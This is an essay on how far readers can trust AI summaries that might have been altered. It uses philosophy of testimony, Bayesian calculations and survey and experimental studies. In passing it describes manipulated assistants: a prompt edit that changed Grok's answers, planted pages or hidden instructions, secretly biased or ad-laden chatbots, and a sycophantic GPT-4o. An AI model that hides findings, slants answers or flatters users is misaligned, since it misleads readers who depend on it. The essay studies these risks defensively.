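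The man infers that there is no protest from two premises: he hasn't heard of one, and he would have if there were one. The second premise is about coverage. It holds only if someone is in a position to notice a protest, that person reports it, and the report reaches him in time. If any of these conditions fails, hearing nothing on the radio gives him no reason to believe there is no protest.

In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. But the news had given the subject relatively little attention. Nobody had deceived him, and his reasoning would have been sound for a subject that the news covers closely.

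A summary that omits the four bad taps hides them from the resident and also lets her take their absence as evidence that no tap failed. When she reads that the average was 4 and the limit is 10, she may well think that the assistant would have mentioned any tap over the limit, since assistants usually do. Similarly, a Grok user in February 2025 who saw no mention of accusations that Musk spread misinformation might have concluded that nobody of note was making them.

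If a short summary doesn't mention a problem, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one, even without tampering, because two sentences leave out nearly everything in a thirty-page report. A reader can get stronger evidence by asking a direct question, such as "Did any tap exceed the limit?" An untampered assistant that has read the table should then report the four taps. A manipulator could no longer hide them by omission and would need the assistant to state a falsehood, which the reader could detect by checking the linked table. This works only for omissions the reader thinks to ask about. The resident might ask about lead but not about whether the utility had skipped a street.

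The problem grows when someone depends on an intermediary for months. Suppose the resident gets all her local news from an assistant and has never read anything about lead. She may believe the water is fine because she thinks she would have heard about a problem. A few years ago, she might have heard through the local paper, a neighbour or a notice in the library, and if one of these had failed, she would still have had the others. If her neighbours now ask the same assistant, they have heard nothing for the same reason she has. They are like the guru's followers, except that what they share is a gap in their news.

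### Whether a secret filter makes a belief less justified

Miller and Record (2013) argue in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* that a hidden slant in the evidence a person sees makes her belief less justified, even if she reasons well from that evidence. They focus on personalised search engines and news feeds, which select material for each user by methods that companies keep secret. In an example they take from the writer Eli Pariser, two of his friends, women with similar backgrounds and politics, searched Google for "BP" in spring 2010, while oil was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon well. One got news, including links about the spill. The other got investment information, and the only mention of the spill on her first page of results was in an advertisement from BP.

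According to evidentialism, a belief's justification depends only on the believer's evidence. The second woman could then be fully justified in thinking BP was having an ordinary spring. Miller and Record think this is too generous. In their view, a justified belief is one formed responsibly, which includes doing what one practicably can to find out whether one's information is biased or incomplete. What is practicable changes with technology. Judges at early Olympic sprints called close finishes by eye, but once photo-finish cameras were available, a responsible judge had to use them.

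A secret filter can undermine justification in two ways. If a reader's belief depends on inspecting the filter, it isn't fully justified, though she isn't at fault because she can't inspect it. But she can usually check other sources, and she is at fault if she skips an easy check. Miller and Record therefore recommend using other media. A blog reader can look at the headlines on a major news site or watch the evening news, and a Facebook user can visit the profiles of friends who have dropped out of the feed. Both can do this without understanding the algorithm, as long as they know it might be slanted. Miller and Record don't generally accept ignorance of that possibility as an excuse.

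Miller and Record's remedy assumes that some other source covers the question. That is reasonable for an oil spill, but the evening news won't report on forty taps in one town. The resident could instead check the laboratory's report, which may be one click away, and by their standard she probably ought to. If no alternative exists, they suggest that she hold the belief less firmly, or believe only that *according to the assistant* the water passed. They don't find this very satisfying, but it is accurate, and on many obscure questions a reader may not be entitled to a stronger belief.

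*Appraising Black-Boxed Technology* is more optimistic, and considers reasons users can acquire for trusting a web device without seeing its inner workings. Goldman's evidence about interests and track records seems to be of this kind. Such reasons can support relying on assistants in general, but they are weakest where someone has tampered with a particular answer.

### The objection from older media

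This argument seems to count against more than AI summaries. A newspaper editor can drop a story without telling readers, an encyclopedia can leave out an embarrassing episode, and a search engine can push a critic's site to the fifth page of results. Few readers have ever been able to show that none of this had happened to what they were reading. If they had to show it before trusting a source, they would know almost nothing beyond what they had seen for themselves, and Hardwig's defence of relying on others would fail for newspapers and textbooks as well as for chatbots.

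Wikipedia raised similar worries. In 2006 a *New York Times* article asked whether a Wikipedia article could be credible when nobody knew its author. Magnus writes that these worries were never fully answered and that people "got over them". He attributes this partly to lower standards and partly to Wikipedia changing its policies to make misinformation harder to introduce.

Miller and Record consider a version of the objection, that relying on a filtered feed is no different from relying on like-minded friends, Fox News or the *New York Times*. They answer with three differences that Pariser identified. The filter is personal, while even a specialised channel broadcasts the same thing to its whole audience. The filter is also invisible, and people don't choose it. Invisibility is the least convincing of the three differences, since a newspaper's readers can't see a dropped story either.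 They may know the paper's general leanings, but not which stories it left out that day.

The objection does succeed against the demand for proof. The mere possibility of unseen tampering can't be enough to make a belief unjustified.

Reliabilists explain this by holding that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. If nobody has tampered with the resident's assistant and it generally reads reports correctly, she can be justified in believing its answer, just as she can learn the time from a working clock without opening the case. Goldberg's version, as Palermos sets it out, distinguishes global from local reliability. A process is globally reliable if it would produce mostly true beliefs in the circumstances where people normally use it, and locally reliable if it would do so in circumstances like the present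 ones. Justification requires only global reliability, but knowledge requires both. On this account, a resident who reads an altered answer from a generally reliable assistant has a justified belief but not knowledge.

This is a good answer to the sceptic because it allows people to know things from newspapers and summaries without proving that nobody interfered. It is much less help to someone deciding what to believe. The resident learns that she is justified if the process is reliable, but she wanted to find out whether it is reliable on this question. Two residents of different towns could have the same reasons for believing their summaries even though only one of them has knowledge.

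Reliabilists also have to decide what counts as the belief-forming process. Miller and Record imagine two people with the same mental abilities who run the same Google search and get different results. If the process includes only what happens in their heads, reliabilism can't explain why one person's belief is better justified than the other's. If it also includes the search engine's filter, its reliability depends partly on who can alter the filter and how often they do. Tampering therefore still matters under the reliabilist reply, because justification depends on facts about the medium that the reader may not know, such as how easily someone could slant it and how likely others would be to notice.

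### What may be different about AI intermediaries

Older media have some protection against hidden slanting because many people see the same text. When a local newspaper prints that all forty taps passed, its readers include the chemist who tested them, the utility's critics and a parent from the harbour who has seen the results for her own street. Any of them can complain, and the paper may have to print a correction. Most readers don't check the report themselves and rely on the few who do. An AI summary written for one person has no such audience, so the chemist will probably never see the resident's answer.

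Comparing a saved summary with a neighbour's does little to reveal tampering, because an AI assistant's answers normally vary. If a newspaper printed different versions of a story for two streets, readers who compared copies would have reason to be suspicious.

Personalisation makes comparison even harder. Google has personalised its search results since December 2009, but those results still list several named sources, and each link leads to a page that other people can read too. A personalised summary may have wording that only one reader sees.

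Control over AI summaries is also more centralized than control over a newspaper. An owner who wants to slant a newspaper's coverage for years usually needs the cooperation of editors and reporters, who may object, resign or tell a rival paper. By xAI's account, one employee changed Grok's responses by editing its prompt. The difference is one of degree, since a news agency's mistake can appear in hundreds of newspapers in a day, although everyone can see what those newspapers print.

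Older media also leave records. Libraries keep old newspapers, and Wikipedia's page histories let anyone see who changed a sentence and when. Search engines are closer to AI intermediaries here, because they change their rankings without publishing the earlier ones, so the objection from older media is strongest when it is based on search. No public archive holds the answers an assistant gave last week. If someone altered the answer about lead on Tuesday and restored it on Wednesday, the evidence would be in the provider's logs and in the chat histories of the people who asked on Tuesday, and those people would have no particular reason to look.

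## How much a possibly altered summary should change a belief

Even if the resident can't find out whether someone altered Tuesday's answer, she can use probability theory to work out how much it should change her belief, once she has a guess at how likely tampering is. All the numbers below about her town and her assistant are illustrative, not measurements.

Bayesian updating means revising a belief according to how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the resident thinks the water is as likely to have passed as failed, so her odds are 1 to 1. Her assistant answers "passed" nine times in ten when the water passed and one time in ten when it failed. That answer is nine times more likely if the water passed than if it failed, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90 that the water passed.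 An answer that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her belief, however confident it sounds.

### A witness who may not have looked

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source that is perfectly reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. If *r* and *a* are both one half, a true claim gets a positive report three-quarters of the time and a false claim one quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a positive report raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that real witnesses don't answer at random, and that the randomiser represents the listener's ignorance of how a bad source arrives at its reports.

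A manipulator chooses the answer rather than leaving it to chance. If the utility wants the resident to read "passed", an altered summary will give her that answer whatever the laboratory found, which amounts to setting *a* to 1. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) similarly replaces random sources with systematically biased ones. The model of an intact summary also needs to change, since AI assistants make mistakes even without tampering. Let *h* be the rate at which an intact summary states a claim when it is true, and *f* the rate at which it states a claim when it is false. In the example, *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1.

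Let *m* be the resident's probability that someone has tampered with the summary on this question. If the water passed, she can read "passed" because the summary is intact and right, which has probability (1 − *m*)*h*, or because someone altered it, which has probability *m*. If the water failed, she can read "passed" because an intact summary made a mistake, with probability (1 − *m*)*f*, or again because of tampering. Dividing one total by the other gives

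LR = [(1 − *m*)*h* + *m*] / [(1 − *m*)*f* + *m*].

The table shows what follows from even odds, for the ordinary assistant and for one that never makes an honest mistake.

| Tampering probability *m* | LR, ordinary assistant | Belief that the water passed | LR, flawless assistant | Belief that the water passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.90 | unlimited | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 6.2 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.95 |
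| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.67 |

Tampering weakens the evidence almost entirely by increasing the fraction's denominator. When *m* rises from 0 to 0.2, the chance of reading "passed" about bad water rises from 0.10 to 0.28, while the chance of reading it about good water rises only from 0.90 to 0.92.

For a flawless assistant, *h* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the formula simplifies to 1/*m*. No assistant can do better, because the top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below *m*. Readers therefore can't decide how far to trust a summary from accuracy scores alone. At *m* = 0.2, eliminating every honest mistake would raise the resident's belief from 0.77 to 0.83. Halving *m* without fixing any mistakes would raise it by almost the same amount.

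If she reads "failed", she knows that the summary is intact, because an altered one would have said "passed". The likelihood ratio is then 1/9 for any *m* below 1, and her belief that the water passed falls to 0.10. This assumes that nobody wants the water to look bad, though a company selling bottled water might. If she reads "passed", she should become more confident about the water but also more suspicious of the summary. An *m* of 0.2 should rise to 0.33, because intact summaries would say "passed" only half the time and altered ones always do.

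### Why a clean record may not lower *m*

Bovens and Hartmann also model calibration. An archaeologist who doubts a new dating technique can try it on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. If the technique gets those right, she can trust it more on undated ones. The inference works because, in the model, the technique has the same reliability for every artefact.

Suppose the resident tests her assistant in the same way, on ten questions whose answers she knows, and it gets all ten right. If tampering would affect every answer and leave the assistant right only half the time, ten correct answers are about 357 times as likely from an intact assistant that is right nine times in ten. Her *m* should fall from 0.2 to less than 0.001. But if a manipulator would have altered only the answer about lead, ten correct answers on other subjects are equally likely with or without tampering, so *m*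 stays at 0.2. In that case the test helps her estimate *h* and *f* but not *m*, which is a stronger form of Magnus's worry about calibration.

She may not know which kind of tampering to suspect. If she splits her 0.2 evenly between the two, the ten correct answers nearly rule out general tampering, and *m* settles at about 0.11, where it would stay even after a thousand more correct answers.

### When several assistants agree

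Now suppose that three assistants all report that the water passed, and that *m* is 0.05 for each. If tampering and honest mistakes both occur independently across the three, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. The product is about 243, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.996.

If a single planted source would alter all three answers or none of them, the calculation changes to

LR = [(1 − *m*)*h*³ + *m*] / [(1 − *m*)*f*³ + *m*],

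which is about 15, for a belief of 0.94. Three honest mistakes in a row are very unlikely, so agreement almost eliminates that explanation. It does nothing to the other one. The ceiling of 1/*m*, here 20, applies to three assistants or three hundred, which is Goldman's point about the guru's followers with a number attached.

More agreement can weaken the case. With ten unanimous assistants and the same shared risk, the likelihood ratio drops to about 8. If the water is good, ten honest assistants that are each right nine times in ten would all answer "passed" only about a third of the time, so unanimity makes a planted source more likely. Bovens and Hartmann found a related effect with a single instrument. If the instrument is probably unreliable, and unreliable instruments usually give positive reports, a second positive report from it on a different, weak test of the same hypothesis can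 lower confidence in the hypothesis. A reader who already had doubts might reasonably become less confident in the utility after reading a summary in which every finding about it is favourable.

She could also ask the same assistant again. Bovens and Hartmann show that this sometimes works better than consulting a second source. In one of their examples, two positive reports from one instrument raise an even-odds hypothesis to 0.80, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77, because an instrument that repeats its report is less likely to be a randomiser. That advantage depends on a low *a*. If an altered source always says yes, their condition implies that a second source is always better. An altered assistant repeats its answers as consistently as an intact one, so asking again can expose an accidental error but not lasting tampering.

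The figure of 243 is too high even without a manipulator, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were also more likely to share their errors. None of these experiments asked models to summarize a document they were given, and having the text should prevent some of the errors.

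It is less clear how often one planted page would reach several assistants. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, so a page that misleads one may never reach another. But when a question has only three relevant pages on the web, assistants have few others to draw on, so the resident should stay much nearer to 15 than to 243.

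### What silence is worth

The same method covers the reasoning Goldberg described, in which a person infers that something is false because they haven't heard about it. Suppose the resident gives a probability of 0.3 that the water contains a second contaminant, and the summary of the laboratory's report doesn't mention one. An intact summary would mention a second contaminant with probability 0.8 if there were one, and never if there weren't. An altered summary wouldn't mention one in either case.

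The chance that the summary doesn't mention the contaminant is 0.2(1 − *m*) + *m* if the contaminant is present and 1 if it isn't. With no risk of tampering, a summary that doesn't mention it lowers her probability that it is present from 0.3 to 0.08. With *m* = 0.2, her probability falls only to 0.13, which is about two-thirds higher.

The figure of 0.8 suits a summary meant to list contaminants. A two-sentence answer about lead might mention another problem only one time in five, in which case silence leaves her belief at about 0.26 whether *m* is 0 or 0.2. Tampering makes little difference here because the silence was already weak evidence.

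### Fallis and the mimics

Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that realistic fake videos reduce the information that all videos carry, including genuine ones. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he says that a signal carries information about a situation if it is more likely to occur in that situation than otherwise. The larger the ratio between these two probabilities, the more information the signal carries. This is the likelihood ratio used in the earlier calculations.

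His analogy comes from snakes. A coral snake's stripes warn predators that it is venomous. Some harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and where they are common, the stripes carry less information, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. An altered summary is like the king snake. Even if the resident's assistant is intact and correctly reports that the water passed, her belief should rise only to 0.77 rather than 0.90 when *m* is 0.2, because she can't rule out tampering.

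The mere possibility of alteration may not deserve so much weight. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, distinguishes three views of when fakes undermine the support that genuine material gives. On the first, it depends on how many relevant and convincing fakes exist. On the second, it depends on whether people can make them. Harris rejects the second view partly because anyone can lie, and people still learn things from one another. He prefers the third, a "propensity view", on which the danger depends on people's motive and ability to make fakes, and on how willing and able others are to remove them. On this view, a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake.

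On this view, *m* is estimated for each question rather than for each assistant, and it depends partly on who would gain from the answer. Harris also advises people to rely on trusted channels, because a trusted channel gives them a reason to believe material beyond how real it looks. This advice is harder to apply to AI intermediaries, since a planted page or a hidden instruction reaches the reader through the channel she trusts.

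Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, agree with Fallis that fakes reduce information but deny that the threat is serious. In nature, they argue, signals stay mostly honest because sender and receiver share an interest, because faking the signal is hard or takes a lot of resources, or because cheats are punished. They find similar protections in photography, where a convincing fake has usually taken more work than an ordinary snapshot. Summaries have less of this protection. Providers and readers usually share an interest in accurate answers, but a false sentence takes no more skill to write than a true one, and nobody can be punished for an alteration that goes undetected.

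Their other argument applies better to summaries. A signal can be worth heeding even if it is usually fake, as long as being fooled does little harm and missing a genuine signal does a lot. A bee that visits a flower without pollen loses very little, unless the flower is carnivorous. If most fake videos showed cats in funny situations, people could go on believing videos and end up with only a few false beliefs about cats. What a reader should do therefore depends on how harmful an error would be as well as on the likelihood ratio.

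### When the original is worth opening

Let *p* be the resident's belief, after reading the summary, that the water passed. She can drink the water or buy a filter for *k*. If the water failed, drinking it does harm that she values at *D*, which is more than *k*. She can also open the report, which takes time and trouble that she values at *c*. We assume for now that the report shows for certain whether the water passed.

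If she doesn't open it, she takes the cheaper of two options: drinking, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, or buying the filter for *k*. If she does open it, she pays *c* and buys the filter only if the water failed, for an expected total of *c* + (1 − *p*)*k*. Opening the report is therefore worthwhile when

*c* < the smaller of (1 − *p*)(*D* − *k*) and *pk*.

The first term is the loss that checking prevents for someone who would otherwise have drunk bad water, and the second is the loss it prevents for someone who would otherwise have bought a filter she didn't need.

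Suppose *D* is $500, the filter costs $100, and finding the table and working out how the rule applies takes an hour, which she values at $50. With no risk of tampering, checking is worth $40, so she should skip it. At *m* = 0.05 it is worth $55, so she should open the report. The value of checking rises to $77 at *m* = 0.2 but falls to $63 at *m* = 0.5, because by then she distrusts the summary enough to buy the filter without checking, and checking can only save her the $100. If the summary links straight to the table and she knows the rule, checking costs a couple of dollars and is worth doing at any of these values of *m*. Checking is almost never worth doing when a mistake would cost her only a few cents.

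All this assumes that the link goes to the laboratory report and not, say, to the customer newsletter.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that tampering is equally likely whether the water passed or failed. Merdes and colleagues defend the corresponding assumption for ordinary witnesses. They note that it would be absurd if vaccines' causing autism could affect the character of the person reporting it. But a utility has a reason to interfere only when the water fails. Suppose the overall probability of tampering is still 0.2, but tampering happens only when the water failed. The probability of tampering given bad water is then 0.4, and "passed" raises the resident's belief to only 0.66 instead of 0.77. She should therefore estimate how likely tampering is when the water has failed.

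*m* is fixed here, but it may rise as more people stop opening sources, because altering a summary then becomes more valuable to manipulators. Some economic models treat the sender as a player with its own aims. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes one by Lipnowski and colleagues, in which the sender communicates through an intermediary it can influence with some probability.

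The most serious limit is that readers rarely know *m*. Audits of known falsehoods don't measure it, and a reader can't easily work it out from the answers. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports from one source and revised their trust according to how well each report fitted what they already believed. Without outside knowledge, these agents were hardly more accurate than an agent whose trust never changed, and they failed to detect a source that consistently lied. A resident who trusts her assistant because its answers usually sound right is using much the same method.

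She can still work out how large *m* would have to be to change what she does. With the costs above, opening the report becomes worthwhile once *m* passes about 0.03. If she doesn't open it, buying the filter becomes better than drinking the water unfiltered once *m* passes about 0.14. She can therefore decide to open the report without knowing whether the risk of tampering is 5% or 20%, because both are above the first threshold.

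## Why readers trust an intermediary, and how far its summaries move them

Few readers estimate the chance of tampering before they believe a summary. Most rely on habits they formed with search engines and social media, which also stand between readers and the people who write the news. Researchers studied those habits for years before AI summaries became common.

### Search engines and social media before AI

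In *News brand attribution in distributed environments* (2019), Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen tracked the browsing of a panel of British internet users and surveyed them soon after they had opened a news story, to test whether they remembered which outlet it came from. About four in five people who had gone straight to the outlet's website named it correctly, compared with fewer than half of those who came from social media and under two in five of those who came from a search engine. All of them had opened the story on the outlet's own page. An AI summary usually names the outlet only in a small link, so its readers probably remember the source even less often.

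Sterrett and colleagues (2019), in *Who Shared It?*, showed about 1,500 American adults a simulated Facebook post in which a public figure shared a health article. Each participant saw a public figure they had earlier reported trusting or distrusting, and the article was credited to either the Associated Press or an invented website. The sharer affected people's trust in the article more than the outlet did. If readers treat an assistant as the sharer, the resident might believe a planted article about her water because she trusts the assistant that passed it on.

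People mostly say in surveys that they don't trust platforms, despite what the findings above might suggest. In 2022 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed people in Brazil, India, Britain and the United States. Respondents trusted news on social media, search engines and messaging apps less than news in general, though many used these platforms every day.

The best-known attempt to measure a platform's influence directly is *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), by Epstein and Robertson. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to research two or more candidates. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, some saw pages favouring a rival at the top, and a control group saw a mixture. The American participants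 read about an Australian election so they would know little about the candidates beforehand.

Epstein and Robertson concluded that a biased ranking could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. This is a proportional increase, so if 50 of 100 people favoured a candidate before searching, a 20% shift means 60 did afterwards. In the first experiment, three-quarters of the people who saw a biased ranking showed no sign of noticing. In a later experiment, the researchers moved one page favouring the rival up to third place, and nobody noticed the bias.

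Critics, including the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, argued that such percentages exaggerate what a search engine could do to an election, because most voters have already decided and undecided voters also watch television, talk to friends and choose their own searches. The results from India partly support this objection, since the participants there were voters in the middle of a real campaign and the overall shift was closer to 10%. Google replied that it had never re-ranked results to manipulate its users, which may be true but doesn't affect whether a biased ranking would work.

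The critics' objection is weaker for the resident's question about lead. She has no firm opinion about last year's readings, nobody is campaigning on the other side, and she may consult only one source. She is more like an American reading about Australian politicians than like an Indian voter.

### What people say about trusting chatbots

The Reuters Institute surveys about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories every year. In its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Thirty-seven percent trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the question was first asked in 2015. Only 22% trusted news on social media, and 20% trusted news from AI chatbots. In Britain, which had the lowest figures for chatbots, 4% used them for news and 6% trusted them.

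The 20% average for trust in news from chatbots mostly reflects people who don't get news this way, because they are the large majority. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The share among users is higher than the share of the public that trusts news in general.

It isn't clear whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether trusting people are more likely to try them. In countries where people trust chatbots more, they also use them more, and this link is much stronger than it is for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people choose to open a chatbot, whereas they often come across news on Facebook while doing something else. If so, the summaries above search results may be more like Facebook, because people see them without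 choosing to. The survey can't test this because its chatbot questions covered standalone services such as ChatGPT and not AI features in search, as the presenter explains in the Reuters Institute's podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026).

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Anyone who could slant a chatbot's summaries might therefore also slant its assessments of newspapers that contradict those summaries.

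The survey's most widely repeated finding about chatbots is that only 4% of people say they "always" or "often" click through to original news sources. That 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 markets, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news at all. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts it with the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news, as if both figures described users.

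| Where people get news | Always or often click through, as a share of everyone surveyed | Always or often click through, as a share of those who use it for news |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |

By their own account, chatbot users click through about as often as search engine users. The Reuters Institute warns against comparing the last column too closely, because the three groups of users are quite different. People who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news unusually closely. They may also misremember what they do, or report what they think they ought to do, so records of clicks are better evidence.

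Among chatbot users who click through to a story, 51% say they want more detail, compared with about 60% of those who come from search or social media. Chatbot users are more likely to want to verify the story or learn about its source. Doubt seems to prompt more of their clicks, so they may be less likely to check a summary that has been altered without raising doubt.

### How links and labels affect trust

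Experiments can test how an answer's presentation affects trust, separately from its content. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccination. They had collected the answers from Google's AI summaries in January 2024. Some participants saw an answer labelled as AI-generated, while others saw the same words laid out as an ordinary search result. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, complete, unbiased and trustworthy the answer was.

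On average, people trusted the same words less when they thought AI had written them. This result was less certain than the others because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when the researchers analysed the data differently. People who often used AI search trusted the AI answers more than people who rarely or never used it.

Adding links to sources increased trust in the AI answers by about the same amount whether the links were the original ones or included a broken or invented one. Li and Aral conclude that links create a "veneer of rigor". But their test of bad links was mild. They replaced only one reference per answer in seven of the nine answers, and left the other two alone because Google's own references for them were already hallucinated. A participant could have opened a good link and found nothing wrong. In this experiment, one bad link did not reduce trust,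 but people might have reacted differently if every link had been bad.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people to ask their own questions on a website, which sent the questions to ChatGPT and returned short answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants the citations matched the answer, while for others they were drawn at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might link to a page about cooking.

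People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. One citation increased trust as much as five. Participants used the mouse to check citations in just under 10% of the answers that had any, and when they checked, they tended to report less trust in the answer. Perhaps they were disappointed by what they found, or they checked because they already had doubts.

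The quality of citations matters to readers, but even bad citations can make a claim more believable than having none. This helps a manipulator, though one who attaches a falsehood to the real laboratory report doesn't need a bad link.

Some signals that were more honest reduced trust instead. When Li and Aral highlighted statements that Google could not support, people trusted the whole answer less, even if other statements were highlighted in green as well supported. Explaining how AI search works made no difference on average. People did respond to a line giving a made-up percentage of users who had found the information helpful. A provider that wants users' trust therefore has a reason to show plenty of links and hide its uncertainty.

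### How far a one-sided summary moves opinion

Readers can trust a summary without changing their minds because of it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured how much summaries changed the attitudes of 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

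The summaries contained only information already on the page, so they resemble the omission in the water example. On a six-point scale, participants who read about benefits rated the food or practice 0.38 points more favourably than people who saw no summary, and those who read about harms rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Each difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small.

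The summaries about harms also made people less willing to consume the product and changed their support for restricting it. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries at the top changed attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, but placement had no reliable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Distrust of AI offered some protection against summaries about benefits, which clearly changed the attitudes only of people who scored above about 3.4 on a six-point scale of trust in AI. Summaries about harms changed attitudes about equally whether people trusted AI or not. People who knew little about a subject were easier to persuade of its benefits. A reassuring summary about lead would therefore probably work best on someone who trusts AI and knows little about lead.

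Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared AI summaries with the reviews they summarize. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description, then saw Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers reversed every judgement in some of the summaries, changing "fast" autofocus to "slow", for example, and used both favourable and unfavourable sets of reviews.

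On average, an AI summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. The paper's statistical model implies a shift of about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same effect in either order. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants gave more weight to the reviews, and one explained, "I listen to people over AI."

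This helps only readers who open the source, because the original material can correct their first impression. Amazon and Google both put the summary first, and readers who stop there don't get that correction.

Unfavourable summaries changed attitudes much more than favourable ones. In the same model, an unfavourable summary that came first lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a favourable one raised them by only 0.3. The seller's description may already have given people a good opinion of the product, leaving less room for praise to improve it.

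A utility can gain from altering a summary even if the resident already thinks her water is fine. It only has to stop her from reading that four taps failed. The effect of tampering is the difference between what she believes after the altered summary and what she would have believed after an honest one. In the Amazon experiment, the gap between a favourable and an unfavourable summary was about 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the gap was 0.77 points, twice the effect of either summary compared with no summary.

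Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews only 15.6% of the time, but the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27–28% of cases. They often ranked the reviews higher when the summary had influenced them more, but rarely made the opposite mistake.

The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance". They had not planned the analysis, and a ranking of helpfulness is an imperfect measure of whether people know what influenced them. A participant might realise that the summary had changed her mind and still think the reviews were more helpful because they gave reasons. The summaries were also more extreme than real ones, and opinions about garbage bags may be easier to change than opinions about drinking water.

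### Whether people notice a hidden slant

Participants in these experiments could see most of what the summaries left out. Other researchers have given people an assistant with a hidden bias and no omitted material to compare against its output. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side, and most participants did not notice the assistant's bias.

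*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which about 300 Americans discussed unfamiliar political issues, and how to divide a city's budget, with a chatbot that was either neutral or secretly liberal or conservative. Participants moved towards the biased chatbot's position even when it was the opposite of their own party's. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

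Hidden advertising also seems hard to spot. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers and tested it with 179 people. The participants had difficulty detecting the advertisements and tended to prefer the answers that contained them. A company that tested such answers by asking users which they liked better could therefore get encouraging results, much as OpenAI did with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

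None of these three studies used document summaries. A summary gives an assistant less room to argue than a conversation does, but a reader also spends less time on it and has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

If people rarely notice a slant for themselves, a warning might help. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of fifteen political issues with Grok 4.5 in the second. Both chatbots had instructions to change the participants' minds. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side.

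Participants who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Some of this movement may not have been persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Comparing participants who did and didn't see the warning avoids this problem. The warning reduced the movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

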